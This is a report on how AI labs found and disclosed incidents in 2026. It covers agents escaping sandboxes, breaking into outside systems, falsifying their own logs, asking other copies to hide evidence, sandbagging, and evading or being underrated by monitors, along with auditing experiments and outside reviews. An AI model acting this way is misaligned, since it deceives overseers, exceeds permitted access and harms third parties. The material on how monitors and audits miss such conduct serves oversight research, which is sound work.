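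The next two cases came from outside testers. On 29 July Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for several labs, told OpenAI about the misconfigured evaluation in which a model attacked a real website. On 3 August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests. AISI had identified 19 such events, and OpenAI said two of them involved its model. Both tests ran on the testers' systems, so OpenAI might never have found either case by searching its own logs.

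In September outsiders also revealed an incident that OpenAI had kept to itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers published their report on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks. Until then, outsiders could not distinguish an incident that OpenAI had missed from one that it had found and not published.

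OpenAI then began to publish incidents in batches. It released six on 17 September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the disclosure page listed 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the four newest had all happened in June and OpenAI had not known about three until August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical. In one of those two, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

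Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning other organisations about what its agents had done. It had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). News reports repeated that figure in October, including The Straits Times on the 23rd, but it didn't cover later notices and so doesn't show that the count had levelled off. OpenAI was still analysing about 50 petabytes of data and had warned that the work could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

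The highest count comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of those cases public. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that Bonta had ordered the company to provide information on 30 September. He says it replied with a 14-page letter that covered facts it had already disclosed and did not include the documents he wanted. The complaint also mentions incidents involving Australian government websites, according to Inc. Russia (2026). These are allegations, though Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) reports that the state attributes the figure of 80 to admissions OpenAI made during an internal investigation. If the state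 is right, OpenAI had still not disclosed most of the cases it had found by November.

Two days after the suit, OpenAI disclosed another event, in which an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* places the event a few weeks before the disclosure.

These figures, from a handful in July to 80 in November, don't form a single series because they variously count accounts, organisations, published incidents and alleged losses of control. One incident can affect many organisations, including some already affected by earlier incidents. The growth is real, because OpenAI kept adding cases, but nobody can calculate a rate from these numbers.

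### Why Anthropic's first count was too low

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and that the earliest incidents dated from April.

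A fourth incident, older than the other three, happened in January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) disclosed it in an alignment assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. Anthropic had used AI agents to identify which transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) came from environments with possible internet access. The agents overlooked a set of them, so nobody scanned that set in July. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate.

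The January incident was outside the 141,006 runs that Anthropic scanned, so even a perfect scan of them would have missed it. The scan may well have worked properly on every transcript it covered, and the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to scan. In September, Anthropic described the 141,000 transcripts as those in which "we believed" Claude could have obtained internet access. Readers in July had taken that belief for a fact, and the large, precise number made it look solid.

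Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, because it tests whether the search can detect real incidents. But four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, so this result alone cannot rule out a sensitivity of around one half. Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the four as a random sample. They all came from evaluations built by the same partner, and the people who designed the wider search already knew about them. Incidents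 in unfamiliar settings could be harder to find.

The total of four leaves out less severe cases. It also leaves out an incident that AISI reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic planned to assess separately.

The September assessment revised the explanation as well as the count. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and appeared to believe it. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The explanation also affects the repair, because a lab that blames only a misconfigured network will fix the network and may leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

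OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, which in turn seems to have led to a later discovery at OpenAI. Anthropic traced its incidents to test environments that Irregular had built, and alerted the company on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular informed OpenAI of a case involving OpenAI. The dates suggest this connection but don't prove it.

### The September escape and its two assumptions

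OpenAI had used a pause in August to harden and red-team its research environments, so the escape of 20 September tested a system that the company had recently searched and repaired. It also tested the safety case that OpenAI had prepared for this kind of training. OpenAI's incident report, quoted in *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), summarises two of the safety case's assumptions: that the model "could not access the live internet", and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

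The safety case's first assumption, that the model could not get out of the sandbox at all, was wrong. A research model had to identify the author of a public blog post from a set of clues. It found a way to send questions to a public chatbot outside the sandbox, received an answer to a trial question, and then sent 18 more. Fourteen of these passed on clues, and the other four asked for help with browsing the internet or leaving the sandbox by a different route. Most of the replies were useless, the model never identified the author, and the harm was slight.

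The second assumption held for this run. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then reviewed its logs and found other requests to the internet that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. Some had reached an outside service and received a reply, but the monitor had sometimes classified these as failed attempts because the reply contained nothing useful. A separate detector should have provided a second check, but one of its settings excluded the environment in which the run took place. The system did still log the traffic.

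The monitor caught the escape that became famous but underrated others. Zinner doesn't give the number of others, which an outsider would need to estimate the monitor's sensitivity. The monitor's errors are a particular problem for a safety case because the assumption was about attempts that succeeded, and the monitor was sometimes wrong about which attempts had succeeded. Anyone who judged the assumption by the alerts alone would have thought it sound. OpenAI discovered the problem only when an escape gave it a reason to read the logs.

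The run also exposed a weakness that neither assumption covers. It should have stopped automatically after the alert, but it kept going, and staff were unsure whether somebody should stop it. Somebody did about two and a half hours after the alert. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, the responders overran the limit by about two hours. The full safety case may have covered stopping a run, but the two published assumptions are only that the model will stay contained and that somebody will notice if it gets out.

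OpenAI abandoned that model's training run and decided to start a new one, even though the training process had correctly penalised the escape. On 25 September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. During the pause, its own agents broke out of sandboxes through flaws that the August work had missed or left open, and OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed on 1 October. California says in its complaint that the suspension lasted only five days, apparently counting from the announcement.

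### How long discovery took

The table sets some of the labs' statements and restarts beside what came to light afterwards.

| Lab | Statement or restart | What came to light later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 July: restarts evaluations after repairs | 8 July: agents reach the internet through another flaw | 1 day |
| OpenAI | 21 July: discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in | 4 August: publishes two more cases, which outside testers had reported | 14 days |
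| OpenAI | 28 July: reports a "small number" of other cases | 26 September: has notified more than 100 organisations | 60 days |
| Anthropic | 30 July: reports three incidents, the earliest from April | 9 September: reports a fourth, from January | 41 days |
| OpenAI | 26 August: reports that it has used a pause to harden and red-team its research environments | 20 September: a model reaches an outside chatbot | 25 days |
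| OpenAI | 17 September: publishes six incidents | 16 October: has added four more, all from June | 29 days |
| OpenAI | Mid-October: lists 19 incidents | 16 November: California alleges at least 80 | About a month |

All of these early accounts were incomplete, and in most cases readers learned this only two weeks to two months later. The incidents themselves had often gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. On 26 June, a model at OpenAI made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. The company discovered this in September, at least nine weeks later, and the public learned of it in October, about 16 weeks after the payment.

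By contrast, OpenAI's monitor flagged the September escape in a quarter of an hour, mostly because it was checking the run as it happened rather than searching old records. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned about this behaviour from the investigation, so they may do less well on something unfamiliar. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own new monitors and found that one type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the incident that worries the company most.

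OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, and delays have probably become shorter. But the published dates exaggerate the improvement, because incidents that take a long time to find are missing from recent months. A lab might have 12 incidents every month and find four in the month they happen, four a month later and four a month after that. At the end of June, it would have found all 12 from April, eight from May and four from June. The lab would seem to be getting safer even though nothing had changed. Epidemiologists correct for the same effect when they count recent cases of a disease.

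Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page in October had happened in May or June. The page may have listed few later incidents because the company had tightened its controls over the summer, or because many were still undiscovered in the 50 petabytes.

Most of the later finds were new cases of familiar problems, such as a misconfigured network, an unpatched flaw in a software service, or a detector with the wrong setting. The labs knew to look for these but missed them. The message board looks like a new kind of problem, and so does a gap in Anthropic's pre-release testing, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has added such a test and thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

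### What a growing count means

The labs can reasonably argue that an effective search will find problems, though critics can read the rising numbers as proof that the labs had lost control and kept understating it. In July Anthropic stressed that it had discovered its incidents through its own review, and that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Without that review, its public count would have been zero. Anthropic encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

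A lab's count of incidents can rise because its search improved or because more incidents happened. The count is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the share that the search catches. If the logs contain 50 incidents and the lab raises that share from 20 to 80 per cent, its count goes from 10 to 40, though the lab is no more dangerous than before. The count would also go from 10 to 40 if the share stayed at 20 per cent and the number of incidents rose to 200.

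The date of each incident helps to separate the two explanations. All four incidents that OpenAI added in October had taken place in June, before the summer's repairs, so they are evidence that the search was still finding old incidents. The escape of 20 September came after the repairs. On 6 October, five days after training resumed, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The email scripts disclosed in November probably also date from after the repairs. These three cases show that the repairs had not prevented all further misbehaviour, although none did damage on the scale of July's.

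A working search should also find less as it goes on. Anthropic has the better evidence of this. It searched thousands of times more transcripts and found no further incident of comparable severity, which makes it less likely that many more of that kind are hidden in its records. In both July and October, Hugging Face was the most severe case OpenAI had identified, which is consistent with a search that found the largest problem first. But two of the June incidents OpenAI published in October were serious enough to be called critical. The 50 petabytes are the amount of data under review, so outsiders cannot tell from that figure how much OpenAI had already examined or whether new findings were becoming rarer.

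Even a complete list of incidents would not show how many gaps remain. Incidents and gaps do not correspond one to one. Anthropic's four incidents, seven runs in total, all involved unintended internet access in environments built by one partner, so a single kind of misconfiguration may account for all of them. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents combined several flaws in one incident. Eighty losses of control could come from eight gaps or from two hundred. A gap that no agent has used yet causes no incident, so no search of old transcripts will find it.

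Nobody can use these counts to rank the labs, either. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. OpenAI's disclosures include an agent that wrote scripts but never ran them, which would not have met Anthropic's definition. The labs also gave their models different tasks, ran different numbers of agents and searched different amounts of data. OpenAI has responded to California's suit by objecting that all the large developers face such risks and that the state has singled out one of them. It may be right, since Irregular told OpenAI that other labs had had related incidents in the same test environment. A lab that has published nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked, or may have looked and kept the results to itself, as OpenAI did with the wiki.

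This gives labs a reason to search less thoroughly and publish less, because what they find and disclose can be used in lawsuits and headlines, while a lab that searches badly keeps a clean record. OpenAI has nevertheless kept searching. On 3 November it announced plans for another internal security sprint, in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, would use its models to challenge its defences. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI also said it would more than quadruple the rewards it pays outsiders for reporting critical flaws. The increase suggests that OpenAI believes such flaws remain.

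## What outside reviewers found after the labs had looked

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Early access helped the team learn how the system was built, and it later tested the released version. According to OpenAI, the team found two new flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

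CAISI at first judged these flaws useless to attackers because the product's other protections seemed enough to stop a conventional software attack. The team then combined expertise in conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security to build a test attack that succeeded about half the time.

A search reveals a serious gap only if somebody finds the flaw and recognises that it matters. Suppose a team of software specialists has an 80 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, but only a 10 per cent chance of seeing that it is dangerous. The search's sensitivity, its chance of revealing the gap, is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. Even if unlimited time made the team certain to find the flaw, the sensitivity would be only 10 per cent. If a colleague who understands AI agents raised the chance of recognising the danger to 70 per cent, the sensitivity would be 56 per cent, even with the original 80 per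 cent chance of finding the flaw. Hours of testing, which OpenAI has published, mostly affect the chance of finding the flaw.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, according to VentureBeat. It may have been looking for other kinds of flaw, but that count alone would have made the product look more secure than it was. Reviewers can also criticise a design without having found a way through it. FAR.AI faulted this one for depending heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure if an attacker compromised it.

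### Testing again after each repair

From May to August 2025, the UK's AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and internal policy documents. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

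AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that flag dangerous requests. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked the new version. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried the same thing.

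Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. UK AISI published a short statement that referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts about the work.

### Reviewers inside the labs

In 2026 METR began sending people into the labs to examine systems that the public never uses. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to the systems and to staff who could answer questions. According to a summary on the website 4o4-ai, he found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

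METR and Redwood Research then each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that they found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about but did not verify the repairs.

During the same weeks, three researchers from the two groups investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two. After the first visit, the researchers asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were using, and after the second, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back both times.

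The extra visits made a large difference to the evidence. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 more, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then learned that a word that kept appearing in the messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

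The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these findings were new to OpenAI, because the company was still investigating, its staff answered the researchers' questions, and its own report drew partly on their work.

The researchers also checked how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were incomplete, so the collection captured a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. A random sample does not favour familiar cases, unlike Anthropic's check on its wider search in September, which relied on four incidents it already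 knew about. But the sample came from a single message board. The agents also communicated in other places, which METR believed carried only a small share of the traffic.

### When AI agents do the reading

Three researchers had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using free computing credits worth about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers could only spot-check.

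Some of the analysis agents' work was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials and described its actions misleadingly, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious.

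About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no sign that their analysis agents had lied to protect the attacking agents, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could not question the model behind the other 95 per cent, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, even for its own researchers.

The researchers asked their agents to find every transcript in which an agent had falsified part of its own record. The search found 96, about 7 per cent of the total, but missed several that the researchers had come across in other ways, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The true share is therefore probably higher. The cases found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but a more skilful falsification might have left no trace in the transcript.

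### Checking the lab's reasoning

Some reviewers judge whether a conclusion about risk is sound, without trying to list a system's flaws. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then published a joint assessment.

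METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to stop. It expected this to change within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July do not quite fit the definition, since OpenAI had started them itself, but METR had identified the general danger before the incident. The public summary described a level of risk rather than particular gaps, so an engineer could not have used it to fix anything.

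METR states at the top of the report that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Other reviews have largely agreed with the lab. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let automated graders see some recent models' written reasoning during training. This is risky because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to leave out whatever the grader dislikes, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss it. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. It shared a draft with Redwood Research, whose reviewer mostly agreed. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating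 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that the affected grader had effects too small for OpenAI to measure. It scored 1.5 per cent of the training runs of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned dangerous goals in one in a thousand of those runs, and the grader had marked it down each time, the model might have learned to stop mentioning them without any visible change in OpenAI's results. Those cases would make up 15 in every million of the model's training runs. The review gives the figure as 150, which is an arithmetic error. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

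How convincing the analysis is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found it very reasonable if the undisclosed facts support the company, but not at all convincing to someone who assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade. Redwood's reviewer had struggled with the first draft because it lacked crucial information, and his agreement applies to a revised version in which OpenAI answered his most important questions.

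METR's review of GPT-5 was also mostly reassuring, and it relied partly on OpenAI's word. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming in tests. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Later that year, METR also reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release (METR, 2025).

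### Why outsiders may have found more

When outsiders find a flaw in a finished system, it shows that earlier searches either missed it or didn't cover that part of the system. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent are the clearest example, because CAISI attacked a product that OpenAI had already tested and released. It is much harder to show that the reviewers succeeded *because* they were outsiders, since the reviews differed in many other ways.

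| What outsiders searched | Time | Access | Did outsiders check the repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | July; hours not stated | Early access, then the released product | OpenAI reports repairs within one business day and mentions no outside check |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | May to August | Prototypes, internal policies, monitors' reasoning | In part, through repeated rounds of attack |
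| Anthropic's internal monitoring, 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Internal systems and staff | Not stated |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, 2026 | Three weeks, two people | Code, documents and some staff | No |
| Records of the Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Six days, three people | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | No; repairs were outside the agreed scope |

Extra effort alone could explain much of what outside reviewers found. If a lab's search has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of a system's ten gaps, it will miss about four. A second, equally good team whose misses are unrelated to the first team's will find two or three of those on average, even if everyone on it works for the lab. To isolate the effect of independence, a lab would have to compare a fresh inside team with an outside team that had the same skills, time and access. No lab appears to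 have published such a comparison.

A reviewer can be new to a system without being independent of the lab. An employee from another department who has never seen the system may notice what its designers overlook, while an outside firm on its fifth visit may have picked up the designers' assumptions. The mix of skills that helped CAISI could also exist inside a lab. An inside team can't as easily reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the lab, but that independence affects whether people should believe the result more than it affects how many flaws the team finds.

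The timing of an outside review also affects whether it finds flaws the lab has missed. METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July, when the company was already expanding it, and OpenAI might have found some of the same flaws a few weeks later. AISI worked on prototypes that OpenAI would have kept testing anyway. Later reviewers may also have better tools. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws, which nobody could have done before the product existed.

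Outside reviewers can have more access than a real attacker would, or less than the lab has. AISI worked with account bans switched off and could read the monitors' reasoning, so it found some failures that a real attacker would have had much more trouble finding. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data.

The published results also leave out the flaws that reviewers found but the lab already knew about. If reviewers announce two flaws that were new to the lab, they may have found 20 in all, of which the lab already knew 18 (90 per cent), or only five, of which it knew three (60 per cent). An outsider can tell these cases apart only by seeing the reviewers' full results and a list of known flaws that the lab finalised before the review began. A flaw may also be new to the lab because the lab had never searched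 that part of the system, in which case it reveals a gap in coverage but is little evidence of how well the lab searches elsewhere.

### Reviews that nobody hears about

Two pressures distort the public record of outside reviews in opposite directions. Reviewers who find nothing have little to publish, and labs that expect an embarrassing result have a reason to keep it private. In the four-company assessment, METR let any company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if another company had left. Labs also choose which analyses to show a reviewer, and probably prefer the ones they are confident about.

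Tests that need no lab's permission avoid some of this selection. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests run in spring 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office reported that its staff got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained from each, in under 12 hours, information that could be used in an attack. But outsiders can covertly test only what a lab offers to the public, and the escapes of 2026 began in internal systems.

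After examining GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it could become *more* worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR, one copy of a model tried to get another to conceal evidence. METR concluded that a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding bad behaviour, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

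## Experiments on finding and reporting flaws

After reviewers examine a real system, nobody knows how many flaws they missed, so nobody can calculate what share they found. An experimenter can plant a flaw and count how often people who don't know what it is find it. The experimenter can also include systems without flaws and count the false alarms.

In *auditing games*, one team of AI researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. The flaw is in the model's behaviour, whereas the gaps that let agents escape in 2026 were mostly in the software and networks around the models. The games therefore provide little evidence of how well people find a misconfigured network. They provide more evidence of whether people can pick a real problem out of thousands of pages of output, which a lab also has to do when it searches its records.

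### A game about hidden abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK's AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing worse in tests than it could, and a lab may then release it with too few safeguards.

A team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a trigger that only this team knew, so the team could use the trigger to prove that these models were able to do better. The other three were harmless, but the team gave some of them odd habits that might look suspicious. The searchers, also three or four people, received the models, their test results and a weaker model known to be harmless. They could question the models and measure activity inside them.

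After 160 person-hours, the searchers classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and suspected all three harmless models. They would have got three right by calling every model harmless. The only model they described as fit for release was the sandbagger they had missed, although the paper notes that they probably exaggerated their confidence.

The searchers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. A model that already has an ability may improve sharply after seeing a single example, and such an improvement exposed the sandbagger they had missed. The training also convinced them, correctly, that one of the other models was harmless. But their confidence that they had correctly identified the other sandbagger fell from 93 to 49 per cent, so they gained one correct identification and lost another.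 Their final score was two out of five. Later analysis indicated that the same method would probably have caught the other sandbagger if they'd had time to use it on the right test.

In the first phase, measurements of activity inside the models had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they had also raised false alarms, so the searchers gave them little weight. Similarly, CAISI's team found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent but at first judged them useless.

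Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use this training. A lab can likewise cut a network connection it doesn't need without first proving that an agent could get out through it.

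The game is too small to give a reliable success rate. It had one team of searchers and only ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial round. In that trial, the searchers had 40 person-hours and again missed one of two sandbaggers.

### One agent and many runs

Taylor and colleagues were inspired by *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game in which investigators had to discover an objective that trainers had hidden in a model. Anthropic later had AI agents play that game. The company wanted to automate audits because human ones "take time and are hard to validate", according to its post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

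According to a summary of Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42 per cent. In its own account, Anthropic reports that access to tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data was key to finding the objective.

Pooling helped less than it would have if the runs had been independent. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success, ten independent runs have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. The pool of ten succeeded 42 per cent of the time, about the same as the 43 per cent expected from four independent runs. Some of the shortfall probably comes from runs that fail for the same reason. Some may also come from the pooling itself, because whoever combines the runs has to recognise the right answer among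 the wrong ones.

Anthropic built another agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

A much larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), followed in March. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in about 37 per cent of runs. The best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this above 50 per cent. The scoring was generous, because the agent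 could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right, whereas in a real audit somebody would have to investigate every guess.

Access to the models' internals had mixed results. On one group of models, the best internal tool beat ordinary conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours. For a model that quietly argued against AI regulation, it raised the success rate from zero to 88 per cent. But on average, internal tools did worse than the varied prompts. Some tools reliably turned up evidence when the researchers tested them on their own, but didn't help the agent much. The agent used them only a few times, followed false leads or failed to see what the evidence meant.

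The agent's success rate also varied widely by behaviour around the 37 per cent average. It found flattery very reliably, because the models with that flaw flattered in nearly every reply, but it often missed behaviours that appeared only in particular circumstances. This variation affects how much a lab gains by searching again. If an agent has a 37 per cent chance of finding each flaw, two independent runs will find about 60 per cent of them, but if it always finds the same 37 flaws in 100, the second run will add nothing.

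### A test of Anthropic's own audit

Before Anthropic releases a model, an automated agent and a human researcher check it for harmful tendencies. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. The models trained to sabotage did not try to hide it.

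The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models and judged all five correctly. The agent's own report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed the other two, since its notes on individual transcripts nearly always recorded the sabotage. But the agent left these cases out of its overall report, and their effect on the average scores was too small to notice among many milder kinds of misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

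The agent's search was therefore much better than its report. A lab that reads only its agents' summary may believe they found nothing serious when the evidence is in its own files. This reporting problem is easier to fix than a failure to find the evidence at all, because a person can read a sample of the worst cases, as Bowman did.

| Search | Access | Effort | Flawed models found | Harmless models suspected |
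|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Questions, answers and internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus training | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent's report | Conversations with the models | About 2,100 transcripts | 1 of 3 | Not stated |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent and human | The same transcripts | Two hours of human work | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
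| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic agent | Conversations with the models | 16 runs per model | About 37% of runs | None in the test |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tools | Varied prompts from a second model | 16 runs per model | Over 50% of runs | None in the test |

The difference between Bowman's perfect score and the poor result in the sandbagging game probably has more to do with the flaws than with who was searching for them. Bowman was looking for open sabotage, while in the sandbagging game one team had done its best to defeat the other.

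### Planted flaws and natural ones

An experimenter needs a flaw that is clearly there, which may make it easier to find than a natural one. The searchers also know they are in an experiment, so they may pay more attention than people who have read logs for three weeks without finding anything. In Anthropic's experiment, the saboteurs misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to the company, which gave Bowman extra chances to catch them.

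Other planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones, such as an accidental network misconfiguration, because the team planting them in a game can choose flaws it expects the searchers to miss. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbaggers were harder to detect than models that pick up the habit by accident. But they also suspect that extra training restores their sandbaggers' performance more easily than it would for a model with its own reasons to underperform.

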